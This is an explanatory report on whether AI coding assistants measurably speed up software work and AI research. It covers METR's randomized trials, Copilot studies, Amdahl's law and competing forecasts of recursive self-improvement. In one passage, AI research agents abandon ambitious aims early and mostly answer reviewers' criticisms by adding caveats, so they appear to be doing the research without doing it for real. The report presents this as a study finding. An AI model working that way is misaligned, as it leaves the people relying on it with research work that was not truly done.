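# Whether AI coding assistance speeds up real work enough to support automation forecasts

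## What is measured and what the forecasts need

An AI coding assistant is any AI tool that helps a person write software. Some finish the line a programmer is typing, and others take a task and return working code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools every day in 2025. It is harder to establish how much the tools speed up real work than how many people use them.

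Forecasts that AI will speed up its own development often start from the claim that programmers at AI companies already work much faster with AI, and forecasts of automated cyber attacks start from a similar claim. If the speedup is large and carries through to research, AI may improve faster than governments and companies can respond. Chan and colleagues point out that institutions already need years to understand a new technology. If the speedup is small, or if checking and fixing the code takes up the time saved, those forecasts lose their starting premise.

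METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. It has published results that seem to conflict. Its first study of the question was a randomized trial, in which chance decides which tasks or people may use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of February to June 2025. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the company that makes the Claude models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, give its main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice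 as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of that speedup to help from AI.

Both results can be right, because they measure different things and are more than a year apart, during which the tools changed quickly. In the trial, METR timed 16 people on 246 tasks in open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and propose changes to). In the assessment, it estimated how quickly a whole company's models were improving. Inferring the second kind of number from the first requires several assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

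### Tools, and the life of a code change

Completion tools came first. They predict the next few words or lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. GitHub Copilot, the best known, became generally available in June 2022, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Chat assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions in a conversation, and the programmer copies the useful parts into the code. A coding agent plans, edits files, runs code and corrects itself over many steps with little human input. These categories overlap. Cursor, the code editor that most participants in the early-2025 trial used, had both a chat window and an agent.

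Agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread among open-source developers during 2025, and by February 2026 Claude Code wrote roughly 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to METR (2026). Someone who uses a completion tool still writes code, while someone who runs three agents at once mostly gives instructions and checks results, often working on one task while an agent works on another. METR found that participants working this way had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. Results for "AI coding assistance" from 2023 and late 2026 may describe very different kinds of work, so a speedup figure is of little use without a date.

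Software work typically starts with a task, often called an issue, such as a bug report or a feature request. A developer works out what has to change, writes and tests the code, and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase. Another developer usually reviews it and asks for corrections. Once the reviewer is satisfied, somebody merges the change into the main code, and other people then have to fix it and build on it, sometimes for years.

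Each stage takes somebody's time, and studies differ in whose time they count. Task time is the working time a person needs to finish a task. Becker and colleagues counted the hours that a change's author spent both before and after review. This measure is more complete than most, but it excludes the reviewer's hours and any work after the merge. Review burden is the human time spent checking, correcting and accepting or rejecting proposed code. Maintainability is how easily other people can later understand, change and repair the code. An assistant could reduce the author's task time while adding to the review burden, or produce code that passes review but is very hard to maintain.

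### From faster coding to faster AI progress

A forecast of AI-accelerated research depends on a chain of five claims. AI reduces the time coding tasks take. Developers use the time they save to finish more work. Researchers, for whom coding is one part of the job, therefore get more research done. More research produces better algorithms sooner. Better algorithms make AI capabilities improve faster.

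Finishing tasks faster does not necessarily increase output. Work arrives unevenly, and only a few people can judge it. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how AI can lower the average time per task and still create "a heavier right tail", in which a few tasks run much longer than before. Some work also comes back for correction and rejoins the queue, and good changes wait while a reviewer sorts out a bad one.

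Research also includes activities that coding tools may not affect. Chan and colleagues divide AI research and development into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. Writing and debugging code falls mainly under designing experiments. Researcher uplift, the usual summary of AI's effect on the whole job, is how many times faster a researcher would have to do everything, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues, to match the effect of AI help. A researcher who writes code five times faster therefore does not have a researcher uplift of 5.

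Faster research also doesn't produce a proportional improvement in algorithms. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power, which faster coding doesn't increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that each improvement takes more work to find than the one before, so sustaining a faster pace of discovery takes ever more labor.

The last step is simple arithmetic. Improvements in algorithms act as "compute multipliers" because they let a developer get more capability from the same computing power. In this model, capability depends on the product of the compute multipliers and the computing power used in training, so their growth rates add. If each supplies half of the growth, and algorithmic progress doubles its pace while training compute keeps growing at the same rate, overall growth rises from 1 + 1 to 2 + 1, which is 1.5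 times the old rate. To double the overall rate through algorithms alone, algorithmic progress would have to triple its pace. Cotra, using somewhat different proportions, puts the required speedup at about 2.5 to 3 times.

AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI help speeds up progress in building better AI, can therefore refer to algorithms alone or to overall capability, and the two numbers will differ. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at overall capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In the example above, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress would not be enough to reach that threshold.

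Forecasters have built these steps into formal models. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier ones, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE. Both divide research and development into many tasks and estimate what share of them AI can do. They combine that share with computing power to get total research effort, then convert effort into more efficient software, assuming diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project has also described a version based on today's uplift and the time it takes for the uplift's excess over 1 to double. In the simplest form, with a constant doubling time, starting from an uplift of 1.4 instead of 1.2 brings every later milestone forward by one doubling time. A measurement error that would be small in an ordinary productivity study can therefore change a forecast substantially.

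In the parallel chain for cyber attacks, faster writing and testing of code would give each attacker more usable vulnerabilities and attack tools, which would lead to more successful intrusions. The last step also depends on defenders, because AI that finds vulnerabilities can help them as well as attackers, as Chan and colleagues note.

### Reading the numbers

Studies report the same effect in several ways, and readers often confuse them. A change in time can be converted to a change in speed by dividing the old time by the new time. If a task takes 19% longer, the person works at 1/1.19, or about 0.84 times, the earlier speed. If it takes 18% less time, the person works at 1/0.82, or about 1.22 times, the earlier speed.

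Both numbers come from METR's trials. The 18% is METR's estimate for developers who took part in both its first experiment and a later one that began in August 2025. The confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more, or from 1.61 to 0.92 times the speed without AI. METR thinks the estimate is probably a poor guide to the real effect.

A percentage cut in time is easily confused with a percentage gain in speed. The two are nearly equal for small effects but very different for large ones. Cutting time by half doubles speed, cutting it by 80% multiplies speed by five, and cutting it by 90% multiplies it by ten. In an early experiment, programmers who built a simple web server with Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it, which is about 2.26 times the speed. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* reports this as a "55.8% productivity increase",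 which most people would read as 1.56 times the speed. Becker and colleagues use "speedup" and "slowdown" for percentage changes in time, which they acknowledge in a footnote is "a mild abuse of language".

Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies speed or output, depending on the author. Uplift in value is a narrower term for the factor by which AI raises the worth of what a person produces in a fixed time, after they rearrange their tasks. "Twice as fast" in METR's assessment of Anthropic compares rates of improvement in models. It doesn't measure any of these quantities, and readers can't infer from it how long a programmer takes to fix a bug.

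### Amdahl's law

Speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole by less. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the point in the 1960s about machines with several processors, and the formula that carries his name works just as well for people:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/b)

Here s is the share of the original time that the tool affects, and b is the speedup on that share. The denominator is the new total time as a fraction of the old, which is the unaffected part plus the reduced affected part.

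If a developer spends half of an 8-hour day writing code and the other half in meetings, reading, planning and reviewing, an assistant that makes coding four times faster cuts the coding from four hours to one. The day's work then takes five hours instead of eight, so the developer is 1.6 times as fast overall. If coding is ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1.82. Even if code appeared instantly, the other four hours would remain, so the overall speedup could never pass 2 as long as the mix of work stays fixed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who models what more code is worth to AI research, finds the same ceiling when coding takes up half the job and everything else is a strict bottleneck.

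The share s has to come from before the developer started using the assistant. In the example, coding now takes one hour in five, and putting that 20% into the formula gives a speedup of 1.18 instead of 1.6.

The bigger problem is that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work. When coding becomes faster, people do more of it. They might run an extra experiment instead of debating whether it is worthwhile, or build a tool they would otherwise have done without. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as code, can replace another, such as judgment or computing power. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) derives limits on the gain in output for a person who divides time sensibly. The gain is at least what Amdahl's law gives, which applies when the inputs cannot replace each other at all, and at most b, which applies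 when they replace each other perfectly.

For the developer above, that means between 1.6 and 4. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the share of time spent coding stays the same however fast coding gets, and the result is the square root of 4, or 2. The upper end is hard to believe for research, because no amount of code can substitute for deciding which experiment is worth running.

Cunningham's other examples show that the assumption about substitution between tasks makes little difference for modest speedups, but can matter more than the measured speedup for large ones. A 1.1-fold speedup on half of a person's work raises output by about 5% under nearly any assumption short of perfect substitution. A fivefold speedup on a tenth of the work raises output by 8.7% if the tasks cannot replace each other, by 17.5% at an elasticity of 1, by 40% at an elasticity of 2, and by 400% if they are perfect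 substitutes.

### What each kind of study can show

A randomized trial is the best way to find out whether AI caused a change in task time, because random assignment makes the tasks done with and without AI similar on average. But it covers only the people and tasks that enter it. METR found in its later experiment that some developers didn't take part, or left out certain tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out.

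Field studies follow ordinary work, with or without random assignment, and can cover thousands of people over months. They often count lines of code or pull requests. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise these counts without raising productivity, by making code wordier or leading people to split one change into several. *Queue & AI* cites a review that puts gains from AI at 20–60% in randomized trials and 15–30% in field experiments. The review covers many kinds of work and tasks of varying complexity, so the gap between the two ranges doesn't measure how much coding gains shrink from experiments to ordinary work.

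Surveys can include people whom trials miss, and can cover the value of work as well as the time it takes. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and separated value from speed. Elsewhere, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value. But surveys record what people believe, which can be wrong. After the early-2025 trial, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, when AI had actually increased it by 19%.

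Benchmarks test what an AI can do by itself on set tasks that a computer can usually grade. Unlike trials and field studies, they are easy to repeat with every new model. Chan and colleagues warn that it's unclear how directly the scores translate into productivity, and that the tests mostly cover software engineering and leave out work such as choosing research ideas.

The most common benchmark result in forecasts is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks in a set of more than a hundred and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve for the AI's chance of success against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which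 the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; the AI typically finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

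The human hours are also those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that participants in the early-2025 trial mainly used, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The trial's tasks averaged two hours for people with years of experience in the same code, and would presumably have taken a newcomer longer. The average task was therefore well past the length at which the model, working alone, had an even chance of success.

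Horizons have since grown so much that the longest are hard to measure. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

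## Three answers to the question

By late 2026, people who had read much the same evidence had reached three answers. Some thought the studies of coding assistants were too mixed to support a forecast of automated AI research. Others thought AI progress had already sped up so much that the coding studies hardly mattered. A third group accepted that coding had become far faster, but argued that research depends mostly on things coding tools don't supply, such as computing power and a sense of what is worth trying.

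These camps overlap. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, probably the best-known skeptics, supply arguments for two of them. Opinions also changed during 2026, so a statement from April may not reflect its author's view in November.

### The coding evidence is too weak

Software-engineering researchers make this case in the most detail. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed research published since 2023 on coding assistants and developers' productivity. They counted 187 different measures of productivity or closely related outcomes, though individual studies typically used five. One study may time a set exercise while another counts pull requests. Even "task completion time" can mean a direct measurement or a developer's guess at a percentage. They judged the results too different to combine into an average effect. Of 3,746 papers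 from twelve major venues, only one explicitly examined productivity effects and met their other criteria, though they found more studies elsewhere, including in preprints and industry reports.

Most of the reported effects were positive, but these came mainly from opinions and general tendencies, while the objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative findings. This fits the early-2025 METR trial, in which developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Forecasts based on programmers' own estimates may therefore start from too high a number.

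People who make this case also argue that reviewing code and repairing it later use up much of the time saved, and that companies need time to reorganize their work around a new tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor have built a general theory on that last point. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) summarizes their April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", as the view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. By "normal" they didn't mean boring or unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares their thesis with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, and explains why they found a middle ground hard to reach.

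They restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They argued that the speed of human and organizational change limits how quickly AI transforms society more than progress in AI capabilities does. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They treat such a bottleneck as the start of the analysis, because people can also redesign trials and regulations. The same reasoning applies to a software company whose programmers produce more code than its managers can plan for or approve.

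Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more pointedly skeptical of METR's assessment. He describes METR as an independent organization with close ties to the industry it monitors, and says Anthropic commissioned the work. He also notes that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's estimate, though none of this makes it wrong. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to weigh it.

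The skeptics concede a good deal. Wittig and her coauthors accept that coding assistants can support productivity. Kapoor and colleagues say AI has made rapid progress on tasks whose success is easy to verify, and they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take recursive self-improvement (AI automating the research that produces better AI) seriously enough to plan regular tests for it.

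I would be a mistake to read this position as a finding that current tools save little time.

Studies that don't share a common measure can't show whether the gains of late 2026 are small or large, and published research tends to lag behind the tools. But the skeptics do establish that the coding literature is consistent with a very wide range of speedups, so a forecast that takes a single figure from it is much less certain than it looks.

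### AI progress has already sped up

People who hold the rival view mostly bypass the coding studies. To learn whether AI is accelerating AI research, they would look at how fast AI is improving and then ask why.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version. The day after the assessment appeared, she called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She starts from METR's findings that Anthropic's progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025, and that AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace had lasted. Because labor is only one input to progress, she infers a much larger researcher uplift, perhaps 10x. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, which she finds surprisingly close to her estimate. If the effect compounds as models improve, a naive extrapolation gives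 superintelligence within a year.

On this view, the early-2025 trial may have been accurate. It ended in June 2025, months before the period in which METR found the faster pace, and its participants used much weaker models.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace has otherwise stayed the same, though he concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue for it. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with vastly more computing power. If that is right, even a perfect trial of ordinary developers using the best public tools could understate the effect of AI assistance inside a leading AI company.

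The *AI 2027* team changed its forecasts over the autumn. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its preferred method was to extrapolate the speedup that AI gives those engineers, so the skeptics are right that this forecast depended directly on that speedup.

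By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were relying on different evidence: METR's estimate of overall progress and its guess that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From these, they calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%.

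These writers acknowledge large uncertainties. Cotra says the uplift could plausibly be substantially more or less than tenfold. Lifland and his coauthors published quickly and warn of possible modeling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions. They also report that an acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise METR. Mowshowitz lists the absence of observed bottlenecks as a central conclusion of METR's work, then notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

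That redaction matters a great deal because the third group's argument is about bottlenecks. Public evidence supports the claim of a faster pace better than the claim that AI caused it. METR's main published measure is an index of Anthropic's benchmark results, and Anthropic withheld METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. The index also covers well-specified tasks, which Kapoor and his coauthors agree AI has been getting better at quickly. Progress on such tasks could double while progress on vaguer ones lagged.

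### Coding is faster, but research has other limits

Anthropic took this position in April 2026, when it said in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that describes the model's testing) that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. It described the gains as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that an eightfold rise in its own lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, but was still a sign of acceleration.

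Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the distinction between execution and judgment. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent, with six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Both of their papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

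The agents failed in ways that faster coding would not have fixed. They proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. Other AI programs reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

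Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar gap in October. They tested whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

OpenAI's figures don't fit the division between coding and judgment as neatly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November claim that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, while humans were "still central to AI development". The agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Some hard engineering evidently remains hard for AI, so judgment is not the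 only work left to automate.

The other limit is computing power, because faster coding doesn't provide more of it for experiments. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) used this argument to play down Anthropic's staff surveys. Todd favored an estimate that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which he thought would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

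Cotra's argument makes much the same assumptions, treating labor and computing power as joint inputs. Todd estimated the pace of progress from researchers' productivity, while Cotra did the reverse, so they disagree mostly about the numbers they put in. Todd also wrote months before METR's assessment. By November, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he was extrapolating Anthropic's internal data to a point in mid-2027 when Claude would lead the company's research.

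In a stronger version of the argument, some inputs can hardly replace others. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor invoke Amdahl's law and expect little overall speedup if stubborn bottlenecks remain. The candidates they list include computing power, data from real-world experiments, and obstacles nobody has noticed because they aren't yet slowing anything down. They don't claim to know whether such bottlenecks will remain.

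Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, asks instead whether self-improvement would run away even if AI did all the research. In September he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He could therefore accept that AI had temporarily doubled the pace of progress and still expect no explosion. But he also argued that signs of acceleration were missing, and METR's findings at Anthropic, published six weeks later, are evidence against that claim.

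This answer also comes with substantial concessions. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Kirgis and his coauthors studied only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. A second run with a different model and different agent software reproduced nearly all the failures, but the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their known views could have influenced the design. Anthropic's April statement also predates its July models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

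### The points in dispute

Hardly anyone disputes that some early-2025 tools slowed some experienced programmers, but people disagree about how far that result applies to later tools. Those who emphasize the limits of research already grant that coding has become much faster, and Cotra's argument doesn't depend on the size of the speedup. Task time matters most to the skeptics and to forecasters who extrapolate coding uplift. A new trial could settle much of this disagreement if enough developers agreed to do some of their work without AI.

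**Trustworthy measures.** Staff surveys are easy to run and current, but METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Todd had similar doubts, while Cotra treats informal staff reports as support for a number she reached by other means. Benchmarks favor tasks with a clear right answer. Peer review can be inconsistent. Kirgis and his coauthors cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees judging the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them. The remaining option is to trust an evaluator who has seen confidential data, but people disagree about how much to trust METR's assessment.

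**Review.** Skeptics expect reviewing code to take up much of the time saved in writing it. AI companies can account for this by measuring how fast their models improve, since that rate already reflects the time spent on review. If Anthropic's models really are improving twice as fast, review has not cancelled out the gain from faster coding. Most software companies have no comparable measure of their final output, so the question remains open for them.

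Bugs and bad structure can take months or years to show up, and even a good trial usually ends before then. How much this matters depends on how long the code is kept. Poor maintainability could wipe out the gains for a bank that maintains its payment system for decades, but barely affect a research team that throws away an experiment's code after a week.

**From code to research.** The most important disagreement for forecasts of AI progress is over how well fast coding can make up for scarce computing power, and whether a company can get broad progress just by having agents raise scores that a computer can check. Narayanan and Kapoor think raising such scores will bring quick gains in areas such as efficiency, but not an explosion. But they say it "remains to be seen" whether self-improvement requires open-ended research. If it doesn't, the agents' failures in the Kirgis study would matter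 much less than they seem to.

**Transfer to cyber attacks.** Most of these arguments are about AI research and don't fully apply to hacking. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program doesn't need to train a new AI model, so a shortage of computing power for experiments is less of an obstacle. Success is often easy to verify, because an exploit either gives access or it doesn't. Someone could therefore be skeptical about automated research and still expect AI to help attackers a great deal. But a real intrusion also involves choosing a target, staying hidden and reacting to defenders, and a trial in which programmers fix bugs in their own projects doesn't test those skills.

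## Does AI shorten the time real tasks take?

Programmers who used the completion tools of 2022 to 2024 usually finished their tasks sooner. In METR's early 2025 trial, programmers with AI took longer. In its late 2025 trial, programmers with AI probably finished sooner, but so many people avoided working without it that METR couldn't say by how much. All of these results predate the coding agents of late 2026, so they are now mostly useful for showing where AI helps and how a trial can go wrong.

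### Completion tools, 2022 to 2024

The best-known early result, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), comes from a small, well-defined exercise. In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers online to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave GitHub Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without, a cut of 55.8% (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%).

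The conditions favored a large effect. Participants could see the twelve automatic tests their code had to pass, and they didn't have to understand an existing codebase or satisfy a reviewer. They earned more if they worked faster, from $20 to $160. Becker and colleagues point out that Copilot's training data probably contained many similar programs.

In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) asked 96 Google engineers to add a service that logged messages to Google's internal storage. The engineers started from ten files of unfamiliar code and had to update the tests until everything passed. Half of them could use three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its surroundings, and a tool that edits code from written instructions. The engineers with these features took 96 minutes on average, compared with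 114 for those without.

That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038). After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and experience with AI tools, the researchers estimated a saving of about 21%, but with an interval from about 40% less time to 3% more. They worked for the company whose tools they tested, and they warned against assuming that the figure would hold for other or later tools.

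Field experiments come closer to ordinary work, though they count output instead of timing tasks. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three, run in 2022 and 2023 with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams first and to the rest later. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

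The interval is wide partly because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who received it signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminders months later. Cui and colleagues therefore compared everyone who had the offer with everyone still waiting for it, then scaled up the difference to reflect how many people had started using Copilot. This standard method scales up the noise along with the effect. In the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, the offer by itself raised pull requests by only 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6 points, which is compatible with no effect.

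The estimates also differ between companies: 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer. Only Microsoft's is statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture had abandoned another experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimate from the surviving data is a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error almost as large. Including that experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

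If developers worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, 26% more pull requests would mean about 21% less time for each, which matches Google's figure. Completion tools seem to have cut the time company programmers spent on a task by around a fifth, although none of these experiments measured the saving precisely.

### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues wanted to time real work without letting AI change what counted as a task. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and their maintainers had strict standards for accepting changes. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

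Each developer listed bug fixes, features and other jobs that the project needed, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each job to decide whether the developer could use generative AI. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool or none. Because developers listed the jobs before the coin flips, they could not make AI look more productive by splitting one job into several.

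To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time the task took. A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, which adjusts for task difficulty, and ε is the variation the equation leaves unexplained. The percentage change in time is exp(β) − 1, which gives the 19% slowdown. METR reports a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Comparing average times directly gives a 34% slowdown, which is larger because chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

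**Perceived and measured speed.** The developers forecast a time saving of 24% before doing the work and still estimated 20% afterwards. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and paid them more for more accurate predictions. The economics experts predicted a saving of 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, but the developers misjudged the difference AI made. METR considers this error a firmer finding than the slowdown itself, because the confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero but lies far from what the developers and experts believed.

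People sometimes underestimate the gain instead. In the 2022 Copilot trial, participants guessed that the tool had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. In a May 2025 survey by Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), published in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, 44 of 57 developers at a technology company reported gains of at least 25%. Their estimates could therefore have been too high or too low.

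Lower effort may partly explain why developers in METR's trial misjudged how long their tasks took. Some participants said that working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. A developer could reasonably prefer two hours of easy work to an hour and forty minutes of hard work, and might well remember the two hours as shorter.

To see how developers spent their time, METR's researchers labeled 84 hours of screen recordings, covering 74 tasks, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. One participant said he was on Twitter while he waited. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes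 developers less effective?* quotes a developer who recommends using the wait for a subtask or an email.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence against six, no clear evidence on nine, and evidence for the following five. The developers knew their projects thoroughly, so AI had less to add. The codebases were large and complex. Much of what mattered about them wasn't written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility, which the model had no information about. The AI's output was often unusable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. They kept using the tools anyway because they overrated them.

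METR's study has a small sample of 16 developers, and its published interval treats their 246 tasks as independent, even though tasks done by the same person may have a lot in common. An analysis that allows for some developers being slower than others gives a similar result. But the sample can't represent programmers in general, and METR never claimed that it did.

Another objection is that only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before. METR replies that AI slowed those participants about as much as the others, and that leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. But only one developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was faster with AI. One person is very weak evidence, but the trial doesn't rule out that the tools took a long time to learn.

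Developers might also have done more work when they had AI, such as adding features or tests nobody had asked for. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, but this could be chance (p = 0.16), and more code isn't necessarily more work. Developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. METR considers the question open. Developers also chose the order of their tasks, so METR couldn't rule out that they saved the AI tasks for when they were tired.

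The time measurements are more reliable. Developers reported their own hours, but on the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown is 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by reported hours. Some changes had not been through review when the study ended. If METR assumes an extra hour of revisions for every such change in one group and none in the other, the slowdown is still between 14% and 23%, depending on which group gets the extra hour.

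The trial's result is therefore credible but narrow. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, mainly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR had asked them to keep tasks under two hours, so the sample leaned toward small, well-defined jobs. Becker and colleagues said at the time that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same code.

### METR's late-2025 trial

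In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The method was much the same, but more developers used coding agents, and METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

Using AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out AI having no effect. The returning developers' earlier result was 19% more time with AI, so AI's effect on their speed improved by a factor of about 1.45, although the earlier figure includes six people who didn't come back.

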